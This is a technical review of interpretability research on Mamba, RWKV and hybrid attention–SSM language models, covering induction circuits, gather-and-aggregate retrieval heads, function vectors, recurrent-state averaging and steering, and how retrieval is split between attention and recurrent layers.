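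The toy models and Mamba-130M also share a one-token delay. In nine of the ten toy Mamba models that learned recall, Arora and colleagues found that the convolution carried the key to the position of the next key. The next key always came directly after the value, so their experiment couldn't show whether the models used that position because it held a key or because it was one token after the value. In Mamba-130M's sequences, the token after B was random, which suggests that the position matters rather than the kind of token.

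A pretrained model and a toy model thus use the same information at the same place, which is the second of the three grades of correspondence. Showing that they run the same algorithm would require further tests. For instance, nobody has checked whether layer 17 weights several continuations of A by their counts, as the toy models trained on Markov chains do, or gives the latest one the most weight. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit only on artificial sequences, so it is also unclear how much it contributes to in-context learning on ordinary text.

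The delay also appears in a larger model. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied how Mamba-370M completes sentences of this kind:

> Anna, Ben and Clara met at the station. Clara and Anna handed a ticket to

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested Mamba on prompts where the right answer is the name that the second sentence doesn't repeat. They first used patching to stop all 48 layers from moving relevant information between tokens. They then restored one layer at a time, choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always chose layer 39 first, and every set of layers they found also included layer 15. By patching the four parts of layer 39's convolution separately, they showed that the convolution shifts each name one position forward.

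Wang and colleagues saw the same shift in Mamba-130M on a version of this task that uses two names. The task requires more than induction, so the delay seems to be a general feature of how Mamba writes to its state. Neither group knows what causes it.

### Similar states on repeated text

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence of induction in Mamba. Mohan and colleagues gave the model repeated sequences and compared its recurrent states at matching positions. The states pointed in nearly the same direction (high cosine similarity), which they interpret as recognition of the repeated pattern.

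A model can produce this result without doing induction. Suppose a layer's state retains only the current token. Its state at the second A is identical to its state at the first, so the similarity is perfect, but the state contains no information about B. Any layer whose state depends mostly on recent tokens will show some of the same effect, because the recent tokens at matching positions are the same.

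High cosine similarity may also be common in Mamba whether or not positions match. *Lost in State Space* (2026) describes the token outputs of pretrained Mamba-130M as severely anisotropic, meaning they concentrate in a few directions, so even unrelated outputs can have high similarity. That finding concerns outputs rather than recurrent states, but it is a reason to compare matching positions with non-matching ones. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also used cosine similarity to look for the shifted names. They warned against relying on it because it isn't causal evidence, and then tested the mechanism by patching the convolution.

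Mohan and colleagues also conclude that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction emerges. They cite the growth in the state's size as the text repeats, but a state can grow simply because the layer keeps adding to it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one earlier occurrence of A B, eight tokens back, was enough for layer 17 to raise B's logit by more than 9 points.

### Matching features across architectures

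Before tracing the circuit, Wang and colleagues compared what Mamba-130M represents with what Pythia-160M does, a transformer of similar size with the same tokenizer and training data. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large set, here 24,576 per layer. One feature might be active on digits and another on return statements in code. For each Pythia feature, the researchers searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens of web text.

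The best correlation between each Pythia feature and any Mamba feature averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than changing the seed. The comparison slightly favours Mamba because the best match from a larger pool tends to be closer, and Mamba, with twice as many layers, has about 590,000 candidate features to Pythia's 295,000. Features in a given layer of Pythia also usually had their best matches about the same fraction of the way through Mamba.

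Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 169-million-parameter RWKV model. The results were nearly the same, but the correlations were slightly lower, possibly because of how the autoencoders were trained.

Pythia and Mamba can have similar features without having similar circuits, because a correlation measures whether features are active on the same tokens, not how each model computes them. For example, both models could have a feature that is active whenever a token B is about to repeat, but Pythia would compute it with attention heads in two layers, and Mamba with a convolution and a recurrent state in one layer.

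Many of the closest matches also involve very little computation. Correlations near 1 mostly belong to features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, which any language model can read directly from its input. For more complex features, most of the best correlations fall between 0.3 and 0.8. The RWKV result therefore does not show how RWKV performs induction, and no study seems to have traced a retrieval circuit in any RWKV model.

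### Gather-and-aggregate

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) makes the broadest claim that transformers and SSMs share a retrieval mechanism, which it calls gather-and-aggregate. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a list of words and numbers, one pair per line. When the model reads the line "scallops:50", a gather head moves information about the word and the number into the newline at the end. If the prompt later asks for the value of "scallops", an aggregate head in a later layer finds the matching newline and extracts 50 from it.

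Bick and colleagues looked for these heads with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the model answers with the letter of an option. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, and two SSMs, Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba) and Llamba-8B (Mamba-2). They first removed layers one at a time from the end of each model. Scores on tests of general knowledge declined gradually, but the MMLU score stayed fairly stable until they removed one particular layer, when it dropped sharply. They kept the shortest version of each model from before this drop and found that its last two layers were both critical for MMLU.

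Within these two layers, they then removed everything except a few heads. In Falcon-Mamba each channel counts as a head, and there are 8,192 of them per layer. The pruned models scored as follows on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Gather heads kept | Aggregate heads kept | Both kinds | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
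| Llamba-8B | 1 | 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 | 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

With these aggregate heads, Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score, Llamba 95% and Falcon-Mamba 86%.

Pruning shows that a few heads are enough but not what they do, so Bick and colleagues tested their function by masking. Since a Mamba layer can be written as an attention matrix, they could zero chosen entries of that matrix. They allowed the gather heads to combine tokens only within an answer option, and the aggregate heads to read only the last token of each option. They report that accuracy stayed the same. For Falcon-Mamba, this presumably means the same as in the pruned model, since pruning alone had already reduced its score by 14%.

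The masking is the strongest evidence for the mechanism in SSMs, because it blocks most other routes through those heads. But the table also shows that Llama drops to chance when either kind of head is removed, while the two SSMs stay 10 to 17 points above chance, a difference that Bick and colleagues play down. In the SSMs, one stage is evidently still somewhat useful without the other, which wouldn't happen if every answer had to pass through both.

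Llamba's agreement with Llama isn't independent evidence either, because its developers distilled it from Llama-3.1-8B, training it to reproduce the transformer's internal activations as well as its output. Its gather and aggregate heads appear in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as in Llama. Distillation shows that Mamba-2 layers can approximate this mechanism when trained to imitate a transformer, but not that they would develop it from text alone. Falcon-Mamba, whose critical layers are 35 and 36 of 64, is therefore the only independently trained pure SSM in the study.

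### Blurrier patterns and redundant heads

Gather and aggregate heads are less selective in the SSMs than in Llama. In Llama, a gather head attends sharply to the tokens of one answer option, and an aggregate head attends mostly to the token that ends the right option. In the SSMs, gather heads also pick up tokens from outside the option, and aggregate heads also pick up tokens next to those holding the summaries. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state, which makes it hard for a layer to treat neighbouring tokens very differently. They argue that SSMs compensate by dividing the task among more heads.

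Further ablations fit this account but complicate the claim that retrieval depends on a few heads. Bick and colleagues ranked heads by how much accuracy on the word-and-number task fell when they removed each one, then disabled the highest-ranked heads in the full models. Disabling 20 heads reduced Llama's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, while disabling 30 reduced Llamba's only from 60.7% to 58.1%. The full Llamba therefore hardly depends on those 30 heads for MMLU, although a couple of heads are enough for MMLU in the pruned version.

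One reason may be that the model uses different heads for the two tasks. None of the three heads that pruned Llamba relies on for MMLU is among the 50 most important for the number task. The model might still use gather-and-aggregate for both tasks, through different heads, but Bick and colleagues didn't test this by repeating the masking experiment on the number task.

Ablation in Mamba-2 can also implicate one set of heads when ablating a different set would do as much damage. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied heads whose gates open unusually wide at the marker that begins a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, they compared 254 such heads with 254 chosen by a different rule. The two sets shared only 13 heads, yet ablating the second damaged predictions near the start of a text at least as much as ablating the first.

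Ablating the first set also reduced success at finding a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text from 30 out of 30 to 0 out of 30. Ablating the corresponding channels in a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters had the same effect. These results do not establish a retrieval circuit, because a badly damaged model may fail at this task for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Suppressing the Mamba-2 heads raised the loss by at least 1.5 nats on the tokens that Jiang and Zhang scored, making the right token at least 4.5 times less likely.

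### Do the toy mechanisms carry over?

Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and SSMs develop the same retrieval mechanism. Arora and colleagues had found two different mechanisms in toy models, where attention stores the key at the value's position and Mamba does the whole lookup in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of models. The toy models have at most three layers and are trained on a synthetic task, whereas their own models are deep and trained on text, so the toy mechanism may not generalize.

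The circuit in Mamba-130M counts against this explanation. That model has 24 layers and was trained on natural text, yet it joins the key to the value and looks up the answer within a single layer, with the same one-token delay as the toy models. Pretraining and depth therefore don't rule out direct retrieval. Size could still explain the difference, since Mamba-130M is much smaller than Falcon-Mamba, but nobody has traced induction in Falcon-Mamba or looked for gather-and-aggregate in Mamba-130M.

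The difference more likely comes from the tasks. In Wang and colleagues' sequences, A and B are adjacent, so one four-token window covers both. An MMLU option can run to a dozen tokens, and the model must also determine whether it answers the question before choosing a letter. A single short convolution can't do that, so earlier layers have to process and condense the option first. The same model could use direct retrieval for adjacent pairs and gather-and-aggregate for longer passages.

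When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution from a toy Mamba, it learned two-layer induction on tree-structured strings, and they think this may explain the mechanism that Bick and colleagues observed. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because pretrained Mamba models have convolutions, and toy models with convolutions used direct retrieval even on the tree task, where the distance between key and value varied. Varying distance alone may therefore not be enough to make a model use two layers. But models could partly solve the tree task by memorizing common pairings, so it provides little evidence about long answer options.

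Some of the disagreement also comes from methods. Arora and colleagues corrupted the key and patched individual positions to see where its information went. Bick and colleagues removed heads and masked their connections, which identifies sufficient routes but doesn't follow a particular key. On the word-and-number task, which most resembles toy recall, they only ablated heads in the SSMs, so the results don't rule out direct retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* more cautiously describes SSMs as approximating gather-and-aggregate implicitly.

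Researchers could decide between these explanations by patching one pretrained Mamba on lists where the value comes 1, 5 or 20 tokens after the key. If the task explains the difference, the layer that does the lookup should receive the key at the key's own position when the gap is short and at a later token when it is long. If size or training explains the difference, the mechanism should stay the same as the gap grows.

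### When a large Mamba fails to store the answer

A model with a working lookup can still fail because the right item was never stored in its state. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, investigated this in two pure Mamba-2 models, Waleffe and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model and Mistral's 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral Mamba. They used phone books again, but gave the name before the list. The model then needs to keep only one number, so state size shouldn't limit accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the list grew.

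Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists. To find out what goes wrong without this hint, Yarden and colleagues recorded the step size $\Delta_t$, which controls how strongly a token writes to the state, at the number's ten digits in the run with the hint. Copying these values into the run without the hint raised accuracy nearly to the level with the hint. Copying the values in the other direction removed the hint's benefit.

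Scaling up $\Delta_t$ at the right digits also made accuracy nearly perfect, and scaling it down made accuracy nearly zero. This shows that the model can read the number out once its state stores it strongly enough. The patched values are better evidence of how the model normally works, because the model produced them itself on an almost identical prompt, whereas scaling required the experimenters to specify where the answer was.

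Without the hint, the model doesn't set $\Delta_t$ correctly, apparently because some early and middle layers write to the state before information about which entry matters reaches their gates. Yarden and colleagues trained probes at each layer to tell the right entry from the others. With the hint, the token's representation distinguished them after one or two layers. Without it, the probes needed nearly ten layers to reach their best performance, and the gates lagged several layers further behind. Yarden and colleagues also patched $\Delta_t$ in more and more layers, starting from the first, and most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers.

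These results qualify Bick and colleagues' explanation for weak retrieval in SSMs. A fixed-size state may well make the lookup imprecise when the query comes last, but when the query comes first, poor timing can cause failures even if the state has enough room. The experiments concern how strongly the model writes each digit and don't show where it joins a name to its number. That step of the induction circuit still seems to be untraced in pure SSMs with more than a billion parameters.

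## Task vectors in pretrained Mamba and hybrid models

Induction copies a token that already appears in the prompt, but many few-shot prompts don't contain the answer:

> Peru: Lima, Egypt: Cairo, Kenya: Nairobi, Japan:

Suppose a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Japan". To answer "Tokyo", a model has to work out from the examples that it should name a capital, and then get Japan's capital from its weights. If a single activation represents "name the capital", copying it into a prompt without examples should make the model name capitals there too. An activation that has this effect is called a task vector.

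### Extracting a function vector

Two groups found task vectors in transformers in 2023. Hendel and colleagues took a middle layer's output at the token that separates a question from its answer, such as the last colon above, and copied it to the same position in a prompt without examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual attention heads that carry the task information. For country to capital, their procedure works like this:

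1. Run the model on many correct country–capital prompts and average each head's output at the last token. The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
2. Shuffle the capitals among the examples ("Peru: Nairobi, Egypt: Lima, Kenya: Cairo, Japan:"), which makes "Tokyo" less likely.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of "Tokyo" rises. Repeat this for every head.
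4. Rank the heads by this gain, averaged over many tasks and prompts. Add up the country–capital averages of the highest-ranked heads. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the model's internal vector at the last token of "Japan:", with no examples in the prompt, and see whether the model answers "Tokyo".

In symbols, with $\bar a$ the average output of head $a$ on correct prompts and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of top heads, the gain and the function vector are

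$$P(\text{Tokyo} \mid \text{shuffled},\, a := \bar a) - P(\text{Tokyo} \mid \text{shuffled}), \qquad v = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a.$$

In GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues built function vectors from 10 of the 448 attention heads. Across six tasks, including country to capital, the function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so they show how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. A vector made by averaging GPT-J's entire internal vector at one layer, without selecting heads, raised accuracy only to 9.5%.

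The function vector worked best in the early and middle layers and had little effect in late ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a computation in later layers and doesn't perform the task itself.

Heads that carry function vectors are mostly different from induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two in 12 transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads for one mechanism had no overlap with the top 2% for the other, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. However, heads' scores for the two mechanisms correlate, so ablating induction heads usually removes some function-vector heads as well. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy no more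 than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving induction heads intact still hurt it considerably.

However, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for Olsson and colleagues' loss score, at least in models above 345 million parameters. Many function-vector heads also began training as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. If pretrained Mamba is similar, the induction circuit in Mamba-130M may explain little of how larger Mamba models benefit from examples, and researchers need to look for task vectors separately.

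### Steering and ablation in recurrent and hybrid models

Wang, Tse and Zhu did this for the models whose few-shot scores they had measured. They ranked heads much as Todd and colleagues did, using ten-example prompts, but measured the change in the correct answer's logit. They estimated the effects from 25 sampled prompts and one random seed.

They then ran two tests. In the steering test, they gave the model no examples and added each selected head's average output to that head's own output at the last token. In the ablation test, they replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages over all datasets of the same kind, which removes whatever distinguishes one task from another. Both tests covered the top 2% to 20% of heads, with randomly chosen lower-ranked heads for comparison. The results of steering on the knowledge datasets, such as capitals and translations, were:

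| Model | What counted as a head | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | A whole layer | Clear improvement |
| Mamba2-1.3B | One of 64 heads in each layer | Hardly any |
| Hymba-1.5B (parallel) | One of 25 attention heads, or the whole Mamba branch, in each layer | Large in attention, small in Mamba |
| Zamba2-1.2B (sequential) | One of 32 heads in each attention layer or 64 in each Mamba-2 layer | Large in attention, small in Mamba-2 |

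Mamba-2 scored 20.5 on these datasets without examples and 61.5 with 32, so it had plenty of room to improve. Ablating the top heads also reduced performance about as much in Mamba-2 as in the other models. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that Mamba-2 doesn't rely on function-vector heads to retrieve task knowledge and uses its heads for other purposes.

In the hybrids, attention has most of the effect in these tests, but Hymba's Mamba branch also contributes, because steering both branches worked better than steering attention alone. When Wang, Tse and Zhu ablated single heads on prompts with correct examples, ablating Hymba's first Mamba branch caused the largest drop on every knowledge task. Hymba's developers also found that removing this branch damaged the model, but neither result shows what the branch computes.

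Steering was much less useful on the text-understanding datasets, such as hate-speech detection. It lowered Qwen2.5's scores, and steering the recurrent heads consistently made both hybrids worse. The weak results are expected for Mamba-2 and Zamba2, because correct examples barely help them on these datasets, which leaves little for a task vector to restore. Qwen2.5 gains far more from correct examples, so its result needs a different explanation. Averaging over prompts apparently removes what it learns from the examples, perhaps because that information depends on the particular text in the query.

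### Does Mamba-2 differ, or only its heads?

The Mamba-2 result is less clear than it looks because Wang, Tse and Zhu compared whole layers in Mamba with individual heads in Mamba-2. The top 20% is 9 units in Mamba-1.4B, which has 48 layers, and 614 units in Mamba2-1.3B, which has 48 layers of 64 heads each.

The same mismatch affects their observation that Mamba, unlike the other models, uses the same heads for knowledge and text-understanding tasks. At 4%, the overlap is 100%, but only because each list contains one layer. At 20%, the lists share three of nine layers, while two random lists would share one or two.

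Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that Mamba-2's heads may be too small to hold task information. Each head in this model has 64 channels, according to *GHOST* (2026), a paper on pruning Mamba-2. But size alone is a poor explanation, because the heads of Llama 3.2 1B also have 64 dimensions, and steering works there. The experiment also changed slightly more channels in Mamba-2 than in Mamba. Both have 4,096 channels per layer, so the 614 heads changed in Mamba-2 cover about 39,000 channels, and the nine whole layers changed in Mamba cover about 37,000.

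A better explanation may be that heads in Mamba-2 are less independent than attention heads. An attention head normally has its own queries, so it can retrieve information that other heads don't. According to *StateX* (2025), all the heads in a Mamba-2 layer share the same keys and queries and differ only in their values and decay. Any task information the layer retrieves could therefore easily be spread across all 64 heads. Replacing one head at a time would then produce small gains that are hard to rank reliably from 25 prompts, and the top 20% of heads would come from many layers, each holding only part of its layer's output. In Mamba, by contrast, the experiment keeps each layer's output whole.

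Mamba's channels also share keys and queries. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, describes Mamba as having heads of one channel each, and Bick and colleagues counted them that way in their retrieval study. Counting a layer as one head is therefore a choice, and counting heads differently might have made Mamba look as unresponsive as Mamba-2.

The ablation result is also ambiguous. Replacing a head's output with an average removes both the task information and information about the query, such as which country the question is about, and losing either could make Mamba-2 worse.

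Testing Mamba and Mamba-2 with the same units would help settle why their reported results differ. One test would treat each Mamba-2 layer as a single unit, rank the 48 layers by their effect on shuffled prompts, and steer the top one to nine. The other would divide each Mamba layer into 64 groups of 64 channels, then rank and steer those groups. If Mamba-2 responds to steering whole layers and Mamba stops responding when only small groups are steered, the reported difference comes from the choice of units. If Mamba still responds and Mamba-2 still doesn't, the models probably differ in where they store task information.

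Wang, Tse and Zhu came close to this test by steering all the heads in one layer at a time. They report that steering Mamba's middle layers has a considerable effect, but they don't discuss the result for Mamba-2. Even a clear negative result for Mamba-2 would not show whether several layers have to change together.

Mamba-2 does respond to added vectors when the edit is broad enough. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) computed directions that represent concepts, such as countries, in the recurrent states and in the vectors passed between layers. In a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, they pushed both the states and the vectors from one concept towards another at every token in the middle half of the layers. The new concept entered the model's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. This edit changed a concept rather than a task, and it was far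 larger than changing some heads at the last token, but the result makes it unlikely that Mamba-2 is insensitive to steering.

### The recurrent state as a task vector

A recurrent model stores what it retains from its examples in its recurrent states, apart from the last few tokens, which are held by the short convolution. If an experimenter saved all of this after 32 country–capital pairs and started the model from it for each new country, the model would answer exactly as if it had just read the pairs. This follows from the architecture, so it isn't evidence of how the model represents the task. Experiments become informative when they combine or alter the states.

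In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) combined states in Mamba-2.8B, using Todd and colleagues' six main tasks. They split 32 examples into groups, processed each group separately and averaged the resulting states. This didn't work well when each group had only one example, but with four examples per group it worked about as well as processing all the examples in sequence, or slightly better.

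They also built a library of states, each from 32 examples, and looked up the stored state most similar to that of a new prompt. At layer 32 of 64, two examples were enough to find the right task reliably. Averaging the stored state with the new one then improved accuracy on unseen questions, especially when the new prompt had few examples.

The similarity between states is weaker evidence than the improvement in accuracy. States from country–capital prompts all contain information about countries and cities, so they could resemble each other even if the model hadn't encoded how the two are related. Pióro and colleagues found that states also cluster for tasks Mamba can't learn, which suggests that clusters can form without the model having identified the task.

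Averaging has a simple interpretation for one layer. If a state is a sum of contributions from key–value pairs, the average of eight states contains all the pairs, each at an eighth of its strength. One can even join two states exactly. For a text of $t$ tokens split after token $k$,

$$h_{1:t} = h_{k+1:t} + (A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{k+1})\,h_{1:k},$$

where $h_{1:k}$ is the state after the first part and $h_{k+1:t}$ is the state from reading the second part alone. The product is the decay that the first state would have undergone during the second part. In a deep model the formula is only approximate, because later layers receive different inputs when the model reads the parts separately. On 10,000 news texts, joining the states of two 100-token passages this way predicted the next 100 tokens better than plain averaging or reading only the second passage, but worse than reading both in order.

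Pióro and colleagues also mixed two tasks. They took a weighted average of a state from counting in English ("one" to "fourteen") and a state from English–French translation, which made Mamba continue with "quinze", French for fifteen. This output may combine the two functions, but it is a single example, and they report no success rate.

Adding a vector to RWKV's state can also change its output. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added half the difference to the state of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 asked for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. They also steered behaviours such as accepting correction by changing the states of Mamba-2.8B and RWKV. Steering the states and activations together had a smaller effect than the sum of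 their separate effects. Their vectors came from instructions or from contrasting answers to single questions, so the experiments don't show what RWKV's state contains after a set of worked examples.

More recent work on RWKV states has other aims. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) stores states and reuses them to search and rank documents, and *DREAMSTATE* (2026) trains a diffusion model to generate valid RWKV-7 states. Nobody seems to have repeated the averaging experiment on RWKV.

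Wang and Reid found it difficult to edit one concept in a model's representation of a prompt without disrupting the rest. In one of their tests, replacing France with Canada should change the answer to a question from Paris to Ottawa. When they swapped the concepts in both the states and the vectors between layers, the correct new answer appeared in 30 of 192 trials for Mamba, 23 for Mamba-3 and 12 for Mamba-2. The stronger edit, which had worked well for naming a concept, often made the models output the concept itself when the correct answer was something related to it. Averaging states for one task avoids this difficulty because the new question is supplied as ordinary text.

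### Selecting a stored function or learning a new one

In the regression experiments, the state itself is a task vector. After enough examples, the state of Jiang and colleagues' Mamba layer is close to the hidden vector $w$. If that state were copied into a new prompt containing only a query $x_q$, the layer would produce a prediction close to $w \cdot x_q$, because its weights only apply the function stored in the state.

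A function vector for capitals can't work this way, because the model must get the capitals missing from the examples from its weights. The vector only has to indicate which stored function to apply, and ten bits are enough to pick one of a thousand. This also explains why a function vector stops working in late layers, where too few layers remain to look up the answer.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls the two cases task recognition and task learning. A model can do both with one procedure, as *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) illustrates with linear regression. A Bayesian learner that saw some functions more often than others in training quickly settles on a familiar function when the examples resemble it, but needs more examples for an unfamiliar one.

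Small transformers trained on regression form task vectors, but not always clear ones. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a three-layer model with six-dimensional inputs and copied an activation from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them. The squared error after copying was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing and somewhat less than 0.25 for ordinary in-context learning. In deeper models, the information seemed to spread over several layers, and copying a single activation worked less well. A model can therefore solve a task from its prompt without a strong task vector in any one place, which is another reason for caution about Mamba-2.

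A single vector may also be unable to represent some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. Write $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ for the summed inputs and outputs. In a one-layer linear transformer, a single example gives an estimated mapping proportional to

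$$W = \tilde y\,\tilde x^\top,$$

whose outputs are all multiples of $\tilde y$. Suppose $W$ has to map $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ back to $x$. Then $x$ and $y$ both lie on one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$, and mapping back requires $c^2 = 1$. The only possibilities are $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with tasks that require mapping in both directions. With ten examples, the model always switched the case of a letter correctly, turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". A task vector achieved 91% accuracy when the task was only to capitalize letters and 99% when it was only to lowercase them, but 55% when the task included both. Although the theory assumes linear attention, and other limits of single vectors could cause the same failure, the result matched the theory's specific prediction.

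A recurrent state doesn't have this limitation, because it can sum the products $y_i x_i^\top$ over the examples. If averaged Mamba states also preserve the task in that form, inserting them should let the model switch case in both directions, which a function vector fails to do. Copying a single unaltered state would not test this, since it is equivalent to giving the model the examples.

The positive results for Mamba so far all involve tasks that it probably learned in training, such as naming capitals, translating and forming plurals. They are good evidence that an activation or state can select a stored function, but they don't show that it can hold a new one. Flipped labels would be a better test, because these models learn them from examples. An experimenter could average head outputs or states over many prompts in which hateful messages are labeled "non-hate" and non-hateful ones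 "hate", then insert the average into a prompt without examples. If the model still gave flipped answers, the average would have to contain the new labeling.

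## What attention and recurrent layers each do in hybrid models

In Hymba and Zamba2, function vectors had most of their effect through attention heads. If attention also does the retrieval in hybrid models, the recurrent layers may never learn the mechanisms found in toy SSMs, even if pure Mamba models do.

### Answer formats in Jamba

Jamba is a hybrid from AI21 Labs with 52 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for any one token. Four of its 32 layers are attention layers, and the other 28 are Mamba layers. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) tested smaller models in *Jamba* and found that pure Mamba often failed to follow the answer format. Given examples that label film reviews only "Positive" or "Negative", a model with this problem might answer "very good" for a positive review, which gets the sentiment right but doesn't pick up the permitted labels from the prompt. The problem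 disappeared in the smaller hybrid, whose attention layers contained heads that behave like induction heads.

Induction would explain the improvement, because copying a label that followed earlier reviews is much like copying B after a second A. But finding induction heads doesn't prove that the model needs them to follow the format. Waleffe and colleagues later found that longer training largely fixed a similar problem with multiple-choice options in a pure Mamba-2 model, so attention may make this skill easier to learn without being necessary for it.

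The full Jamba could find a statement hidden in 256,000 tokens of text. Lieber and colleagues also tested it on classification tasks with 50 to 150 categories and up to 128,000 tokens of examples. It beat Mixtral, a transformer of similar size, on two of the four datasets and matched it on the others. Four attention layers are evidently enough for a hybrid to make good use of many examples, but scores like these can't show which layers are responsible for the performance.

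### Removing attention and putting it back

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention heads in a later Jamba model and in two sizes of Google's hybrid RecurrentGemma. They hid a sentence in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text and asked the models about it. All three models scored 0% when all attention was disabled while they wrote their answers. Repeating the text and the question, which can help pure recurrent models, made no difference.

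Jamba needed only about 15% of its attention heads for nearly perfect retrieval. With only those heads, its MMLU score was about 6 points below normal, compared with about 42 points below with no attention. Removing all attention lowered its score by less than 10 points on GLUE, a set of simpler language-understanding tasks. Removing attention therefore mainly hurt tasks that need retrieval.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but one of their results suggests a role for the recurrent layers. They disabled attention in the smaller RecurrentGemma while it read the text, then restored attention for the answer. Accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 50.3% for the unmodified model. Attention could therefore find the hidden sentence among token representations built without attention. If retrieval needed any information to move between tokens beforehand, the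 recurrent layers must have moved it. The unmodified model's poor score makes the exact numbers hard to interpret, but recurrent layers may well be able to prepare tokens for a later lookup by attention.

Bick and colleagues found a similar dependence in Zamba2-7B, which combines Mamba-2 layers with shared attention layers. They disabled nine attention heads at the last token only, so the heads could still gather information at earlier tokens. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%.

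Bick and colleagues had chosen these nine heads for their importance to MMLU. When they disabled the ten attention heads that mattered most for looking up numbers in a list, MMLU fell only from 65.1% to 63.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.5% to 40.1%. Different tasks evidently depend on different heads. The results are good evidence that attention does the final, aggregating step in Zamba2, but they don't show which layers do the gathering, because the Mamba-2 layers were left intact in all of these tests.

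The same researchers also added attention to a recurrent model. They trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, each one separately, then assembled them into one model. It scored 64% on general knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Restoring most layers had little effect or hurt performance, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring a single attention head in that layer raised it to 44%, and a second head accounted for the rest of the gain.

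This shows where the imitation failed, but it doesn't show that recurrent layers can't perform the task. The finished Llamba-8B, whose layers were also trained together, scores 60.7% on MMLU with no attention.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* turns this finding into a way of building hybrids. The method ranks a transformer's attention heads by how much removing each one hurts number lookup, keeps the top few, and trains recurrent heads to replace the others. Starting from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads, it gave these results:

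| Attention heads kept | Accuracy on number lookup | Average on retrieval-heavy tests, relative to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 95.8% |

Ten heads are only 2% of the original number. The recurrent heads still contribute to retrieval. In a model with 20 attention heads, shrinking each recurrent state dimension from 64 to 8 lowered accuracy on number lookup from 99.3% to 90.0%, and shrinking it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%. When heads were removed one at a time, 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads proved crucial for this task. Because the attention heads came from an already trained transformer, the experiment shows how few of them a hybrid needs, but not how the two types of layer would divide the work if they trained together from the start.

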